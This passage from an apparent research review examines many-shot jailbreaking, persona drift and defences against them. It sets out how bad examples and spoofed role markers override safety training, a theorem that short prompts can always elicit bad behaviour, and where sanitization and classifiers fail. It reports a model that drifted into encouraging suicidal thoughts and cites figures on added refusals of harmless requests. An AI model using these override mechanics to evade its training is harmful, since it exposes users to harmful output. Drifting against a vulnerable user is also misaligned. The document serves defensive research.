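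The length of the prompt can matter a great deal for models that work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long tasks. When OpenAI trained a model to remember them, the model also behaved as intended for longer. OpenAI gives no figures, but this is some evidence that length contributes to the problem and that training can reduce it.

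Other measurements suggest that the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models while the models played up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and while they behaved as usual. The team used the difference between the usual activity and the average across the characters as a direction for measuring how far a model's activity moved from normal during a conversation.

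The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with programming and practical questions, but reliably drifted from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 drifted steadily while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. If length were the only cause, programming conversations should have had the same effect.

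*ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models from 10 organizations and found drift in long programming sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mostly in how the models spoke and described themselves, which is quite different from agreeing to harmful requests. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary made the context much shorter but did not reliably undo the drift. The summary may have preserved the clues the model had used to infer its character.

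Learning from examples could still play a part in such conversations. A model's earlier refusals should make further refusals more likely, and a slight concession could likewise make another more likely. This could explain why some long conversations go wrong while others of the same length do not, but none of these studies tested it directly.

### Separating the explanations

Learning best explains the many-shot override. The likelihood of the answer follows the same kind of curve for trivia and insults, and the slope varies by task, which a general weakening with length would not produce. Learning does not explain why gibberish changes refusals, why a classifier misses one bad sentence in a long article, or why a model forgets its instructions. Length explains these findings better, though "length" probably covers several separate faults. Inference about character explains why bad advice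 spreads to unrelated subjects and why the topic of a conversation makes a difference.

More than one of these causes can operate in the same prompt, in which case the measured slope combines their effects. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.5, going from one example to 256 cut the NLL of an unwanted answer to a sixteenth. If neutral text of the same length alone would have halved the NLL, the examples account for only a factor of eight, which corresponds to a slope of 0.375. A developer who attributed the whole drop to the examples would overestimate how much the model learns from each one.

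An experiment can separate the two explanations by keeping the prompt length equal and replacing the unwanted examples with harmless examples or neutral text. Every prompt ends with the same request. If the unwanted answer becomes more likely only after the unwanted examples, length is not the cause. If it becomes equally likely after all the prompts, the model has learned nothing from the examples. Both replacements are useful because harmless examples show an assistant that answers every question, which might itself make the model a little readier to comply, while neutral text shows no assistant.

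Liu and colleagues used harmless examples of equal length and found no effect, but their prompts were only a few hundred words long. Hadeliya and colleagues used up to 200,000 tokens of neutral text, but did not compare it with unwanted examples. Neither study shows how much of Claude 2.0's change at 70,000 tokens came from the content of the examples.

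## Can the override be prevented without losing the ability to learn from prompts?

Developers want a model that can learn Kalamang vocabulary from its prompt but can't learn to insult people from it. There is a mathematical argument that training alone can never guarantee this. Experiments with training and with changes to the prompt have been more encouraging.

### A proof that some prompt will always work

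*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small weight ρ, its prior. As in the Bayesian law, each sentence of the prompt shifts weight towards the source more likely to have produced it. Enough sentences typical of the bad source make the model behave like it.

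The theorem has two main conditions. The bad source must behave badly whatever the prompt, so that on a scale from −1 to +1 its average score never rises above some negative number γ. The two sources must also stay distinguishable. However long the prompt already is, the next sentence from the bad source must be more likely under that source than under the good one, by more than β on average when measured in logarithms. Then, for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the model's own average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

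n = [ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/ρ) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness. With β = 5 and a margin of 0.1, a prior of 1 in 66 million gives a length of 4.3 sentences, and a prior of 1 in 10 trillion gives 6.7, so making the bad source more than 100,000 times rarer adds only two or three sentences.

Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so the team fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used that instead. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the ordinary model's behaviour, and the measured length was similar.

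Two common defences also fail under the theory. If the developer puts protective text at the start of the prompt, each sentence of it takes roughly 1.5 to 3 further sentences to overcome, by the team's estimates. If the developer instead draws n answers and keeps the best one, the required length grows by log(n)/β. With 100 answers and β = 5, that is less than one extra sentence.

### What the proof leaves open

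Wolf and colleagues' formula suggests that the finite length of real context windows offers only weak protection, though they accept that a length limit could protect a model in theory. If a window holds 8,000 sentences and β is 5, the prior would have to be as low as about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ for a prompt that fills the window to be too short to override the safety training.

Claude 2.0 was much harder to override than the formula suggests. In the tests with harmful requests, five examples had no effect on it. The behaviours and prompts were different, but another likely reason is that each further example adds less evidence than the one before. Wolf and colleagues show that their result can still hold if β shrinks as a power law. It would fail if the evidence shrank so fast that its total stayed limited however long the prompt was, much as a high floor K limits the effect in the power law. The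 theorem therefore leaves room for a successful defence, but a defence inside the model has to weaken what each example contributes, because lowering the starting probability is not enough.

The theorem also covers only behaviour that training has made rare, not behaviour it has removed. A language model always gives bad sentences some probability, because it gives every possible text some. But the proof needs a whole, distinct source that keeps producing bad behaviour, and a few stray sentences would not amount to one. Very heavy fine-tuning did damage the suppressed sources in Arora and colleagues' small models, but with side effects that few developers would accept in a real model.

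Finally, the theorem applies only to the model's own output, not to the whole product. A separate filter can block a request or replace an answer with a fixed refusal. Choosing the best of 100 answers doesn't allow this, since the system must return one even if all 100 are bad. Filters can also fail, but the proof doesn't show that they must.

### Training against many-shot prompts

Anthropic's researchers got different results from Ackerman and Panickssery when testing whether training can weaken the effect of each example. They fine-tuned a model on good answers to prompts with up to ten examples of unwanted behaviour, then tested it with up to 30. The unwanted answer started out less likely, but its likelihood still rose at almost the same rate as examples were added. They also trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model with reinforcement learning that penalised harmful answers, again using up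 to ten examples per prompt. The result was much the same, even when these prompts made up to half of the training mix.

Ackerman and Panickssery did much better in April 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B. Their roughly 4,000 training items included prompts with up to 65 examples of the assistant insulting users and up to 49 of it answering harmful requests. Each of these prompts ended with a proper answer, and they trained the model only on that answer. The other items were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model had to learn from examples.

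They then tested the model with 48 examples per prompt, or 28 for one of the collections. They also tested prompts as they would look after the company running the model had removed the role markers from the user's text. These are the percentages of answers that their two judge models found appropriate, averaged over the two:

| Test | Original model | Original, markers removed | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned, markers removed |
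|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 55 | 99 | 98 | 97.5 |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 78.5 | 100 | 96 | 99.5 |
| Insults | 3.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 |

The second and third collections were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than how to refuse one set of questions. On three of the four tests, the slope of the NLL curve also disappeared or reversed slightly, so that more examples made the unwanted answer a little less likely.

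On the first test a small slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery used it to project where the protection would fail. At 48 examples the logarithm of the NLL per token was 0.03, and it fell by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of examples. They estimated that bad answers begin to appear when the logarithm reaches zero, which would take nearly three more doublings. Their estimate for this point was about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Based on the stated uncertainty in the slope alone, it could be anywhere from about 240 to 480 examples.

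Ackerman and Panickssery found this reassuring because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the projected length. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) lists the context window of the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B as 128,000 tokens. If the projection is right, the fine-tuned model would start to fail when only a quarter of that window is full.

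### Why the two results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded because half of its many-shot prompts did not use the model's own role markers. They report that the model did not generalise beyond its training set when such prompts were left out. Including them may have taught the model to recognise a run of bad answers as supplied by the user, whatever it looked like.

The lengths of the prompts could also explain much of the difference. Anthropic tested its model with three times as many examples as it had trained on, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the range used in training. Their result shows that a model can learn to resist prompts of a familiar length, but Anthropic's suggests that this resistance doesn't extend to longer ones. If so, a developer would have to train on prompts as long as the context window allows, which is expensive at a million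 tokens but not impossible.

The models also differed. Larger Claude 2.0 models learned faster from examples than smaller ones, so an 8-billion-weight model may be easier to protect. A difference in how the two teams built their tests is a less likely explanation, since Panickssery worked on both studies and the second followed the first's method. Testing one small model with 48 examples can show that training can flatten the curve, but not whether the curve would stay flat at 1,000 examples or in a model like GPT-6 Astra.

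Ackerman and Panickssery also tried changing the model's internal activity directly, an approach that Wolf and colleagues had recommended. They added patterns meant to help the model tell the user's text from its own. Weak patterns had no effect, and strong ones disrupted both the override and normal learning from the prompt. Building the patterns in during fine-tuning never worked reliably better than fine-tuning alone.

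Another variant flattened the curves very well. It also trained the model to predict some of the bad answers inside the prompt, which the team hoped would help the model better distinguish those answers from its own. The model passed the other tests, but the team abandoned the method because it might have been teaching the model the bad behaviour. A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that a training method is safe.

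### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add text to whatever the user sends. Anthropic's researchers tried two versions of this on Claude 2.0, in the test with 205 examples and requests about deception:

| Added text | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Examples of refusals before the prompt | 54% |
| Warnings before and after the prompt | 2% |

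The refusals' small effect isn't surprising. If each refusal cancelled one bad example, ten refusals would still leave 195 of the 205. The warning doesn't need to outnumber the bad examples, because it tells the model directly that the prompt may be an attempt to get round its training. Part of the warning also came just before the answer, which may have helped.

Anthropic's researchers did not measure how the warning affected harmless requests, and recommended that others do so. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, give an idea of the likely increase in refusals, although they did not study many-shot prompts. They added a short reminder to Qwen3-8B's system message, telling it not to answer questions that violate regulations. Its average score on five safety tests rose from 68.9% to 84.2%, but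 the share of harmless requests it refused also rose, from 5.1% to 12.7%. On the harmless requests in OR-Bench that look most dangerous, refusals rose from 15% to 41%.

Training can reduce unnecessary refusals. Wang and colleagues gave the model a document of 107 safety rules and let it decide when to consult them. Without further training, it refused 22.7% of harmless requests. After imitation and reinforcement learning that rewarded both safe and helpful answers, it refused 4.3%, and its safety score reached 99.0%. Some of the training data came from OR-Bench, which probably exaggerates the improvement on that test, but refusals also fell on the other four collections of harmless requests.

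### One safe example at the end

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a defence called SafeEnd. It adds one harmful request and a refusal after everything the user has written. The added text is the same every time, and the model's weights don't change.

The idea came from measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The team recorded the list of numbers that represents the last token of a harmful request and reduced it to two dimensions, chosen to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After one bad example, the request still lay among the harmful ones. It moved steadily away with two, four and eight examples, and with 16 it lay among the harmless ones. This suggests the examples gradually stop the model from treating the request as one it should refuse.

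Chen and colleagues use Dherin and colleagues' theory of hidden training to explain the drift. In their account, the bad examples act like fine-tuning on harmful data, and the safe example acts like a training step in the opposite direction. They argue that one step is enough because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region, which gives the safe example an unusually strong effect.

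The measured drift is better supported than this explanation. Dherin and colleagues' result holds even for untrained networks, so it doesn't show that this prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning on harmful answers. Also, each token draws only on earlier ones, so an example placed after the request can't move the model's representation of the request back to where it was. It can only affect what the model computes afterward. The final refusal may work more simply, as a recent and very clear example of how to respond.

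Whatever the reason, the results are strong. The table shows how often many-shot prompts produced harmful answers to HarmBench requests, in percent:

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals in front | Safety fine-tuning (MUSE) | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | – | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | – | 4.2 |

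The two small models improve much more, mainly because GPT-4o and Gemini rarely gave harmful answers to begin with. MUSE fine-tunes models against attacks spread over several turns, so many-shot prompts were not its main target.

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples. Elsewhere it gives Llama's 63.5% as the rate at 64 examples, and Qwen's 39.5% as the highest point of a curve that starts at 22.0%, so the exact number of examples behind the table is uncertain. The reported effect of SafeEnd hardly depends on this number, since the rate with SafeEnd stayed at about 4% or less in all four models tested with 32 to 256 examples.

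The safe example's effect depended heavily on its position. On Llama, it reduced harmful answers to 4.2% when it came at the end, but only to 42.5% in the middle and 58.0% at the start. The simple Bayesian law doesn't predict this, because it adds up the evidence regardless of order. The effect of position also makes Wolf and colleagues' result about protective text less discouraging, since they considered only text placed before the user's.

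SafeEnd seems to have only small side effects. It added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples, and Llama's average over seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Qwen's rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on the second test. These changes are surprisingly small for a model whose prompt always ends with a refusal of a different request, so independent replication would be valuable. The team tested SafeEnd against existing attacks, and a fixed piece of text may protect less well once attackers know about it.

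### Cleaning and screening the user's text

If a user can include role markers, which show who is speaking, the model may read replies the user invented as things it has already said. The company running the model can delete these markers from the user's text before the model receives it, which is usually called input sanitization. All of the user's text is then labeled as the user's.

In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, this alone raised the original model's share of appropriate answers to at least 99% on all three sets of harmful requests. It helped much less against insults, where 63.5% of the answers were still inappropriate. Anthropic's researchers were less hopeful. In their tests, prompts without the usual markers had a different intercept but much the same slope, and the change in intercept did not favour the defender. Over many examples, the model's internal representation of other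 labels also came to resemble that of the real markers. A capable model can apparently infer from the pattern of the text who is supposed to be speaking.

This may explain why cleaning worked so well on Llama 3.1 8B. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too weak to make sense of the unfamiliar markings. If so, the benefit would shrink as models improve. Cleaning also requires control over what reaches the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can skip this step, whereas protection added by fine-tuning is in the weights until someone trains it away.

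Companies can also screen prompts with a separate program. Chen and colleagues tested a simple kind that looks for text with an unusually high per-token negative log-likelihood, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. It lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers only from 63.5% to 56.5%. Such a filter catches gibberish well, but a many-shot prompt can consist of ordinary sentences.

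A classifier trained to recognise harmful content targets the right feature, but the classifiers in the LongGuard study missed most long many-shot prompts. Checking the text in pieces helped with hidden passages in that study and may help here too. A company can also screen the answer, which is usually much shorter than the prompt. A classifier given only the request and the answer doesn't have to detect harm in a long run of examples and can't learn from them. It would still have to classify the answer correctly, and screening adds a step to every conversation.

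### Does protection damage useful learning?

Anthropic's researchers warned that if the override uses the same circuits as ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to remove the override without damaging that learning. The evidence that the two share a mechanism is fairly good. But a shared mechanism doesn't make protection impossible, because a model could use the same circuits to learn from all examples and still respond differently to harmful ones.

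Ackerman and Panickssery tested this most directly. After fine-tuning, their model learned to label ones and zeros from up to 64 examples as well as it had before. This is encouraging, but the training data included number puzzles specifically to preserve this kind of learning, so the result doesn't show whether the model would learn equally well from a bank's messages or a list of Kalamang sentences.

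The other checks were mostly favourable. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, and no fewer harmful ones. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation scored from 1 to 10, its average fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference well within chance. Its score on the second turn alone fell from 7.45 to 7.12. That could also be chance, but the confidence interval includes losses of up to 0.94 points, so a real decline is possible.

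Fine-tuning changed the model's style. In direct comparisons, the two judges preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, in which it was more specific and tried to be helpful. In long ordinary conversations they preferred the original model, one by 53% to 22% and the other by 53% to 18%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on more varied conversations will solve this.

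Some safety training has worse side effects. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, MUSE raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test and lowered its scores on all seven tests of ability. SafeEnd did far better on both counts, but none of the seven tests measures how performance grows with the number of examples, so they provide little evidence about many-shot learning.

The hardest cases are probably prompts in which harmful text has a legitimate purpose. A moderator might give a model 500 labelled abusive messages to teach it a forum's rules, and a defence that reacts to any abusive text would make this impossible. The moderator may also need labels that contradict the model's usual judgement, as in the experiments with swapped labels. A useful model has to let examples override some of its training, so the developer has to decide which parts the examples must not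 override.

### Teaching good behaviour by example

Examples in the prompt can also make a model behave better, which researchers call in-context alignment. A few good answers can turn a model that has had only pre-training into a passable assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues reported in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that with three examples and a set of rules, about 1,000 tokens in all, the base Mistral 7B scored 4.63 on their own test, compared with 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. They concluded that fine-tuning may matter less than people had thought.

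Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with more models, and fine-tuning came out ahead in most cases. These are some of the scores for the first and second turns of a conversation:

| Model | Three examples, first turn | Fine-tuned, first turn | Three examples, second turn | Fine-tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
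| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The examples beat fine-tuning on the first turn only in the first two rows, and Lin's team had used both of those models. Fine-tuning was always better on the second turn. The examples showed only single exchanges, and the models seem to have copied that too. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below 7.73.

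The examples account for only part of the original success. With the same settings for choosing each token, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on the first turn with no examples and 6.99 with three.

First-turn scores rose with more examples up to somewhere between 10 and 30, then levelled off, and Llama 3.1 8B got slightly worse with more than 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model picks up a style of answering from the examples, which doesn't take many. A developer with only a few good examples loses little by putting them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With up to about 50 examples, Mistral 7B did equally well on the first turn either way. Llama 3.1 8B needed 2,000 to 4,000 fine-tuning examples to do as well as it did with 20 to 30 in the prompt.

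These experiments measured helpfulness, and Zhao and colleagues left safety to later work. A model that has learned to behave well only from its prompt would probably be easy to push into behaving badly, because later bad examples could outweigh the earlier good ones in the same way. Good examples also have less effect on a model that already behaves well. After Anthropic's targeted training, further examples of good answers no longer made such answers more likely, while bad examples kept their effect.
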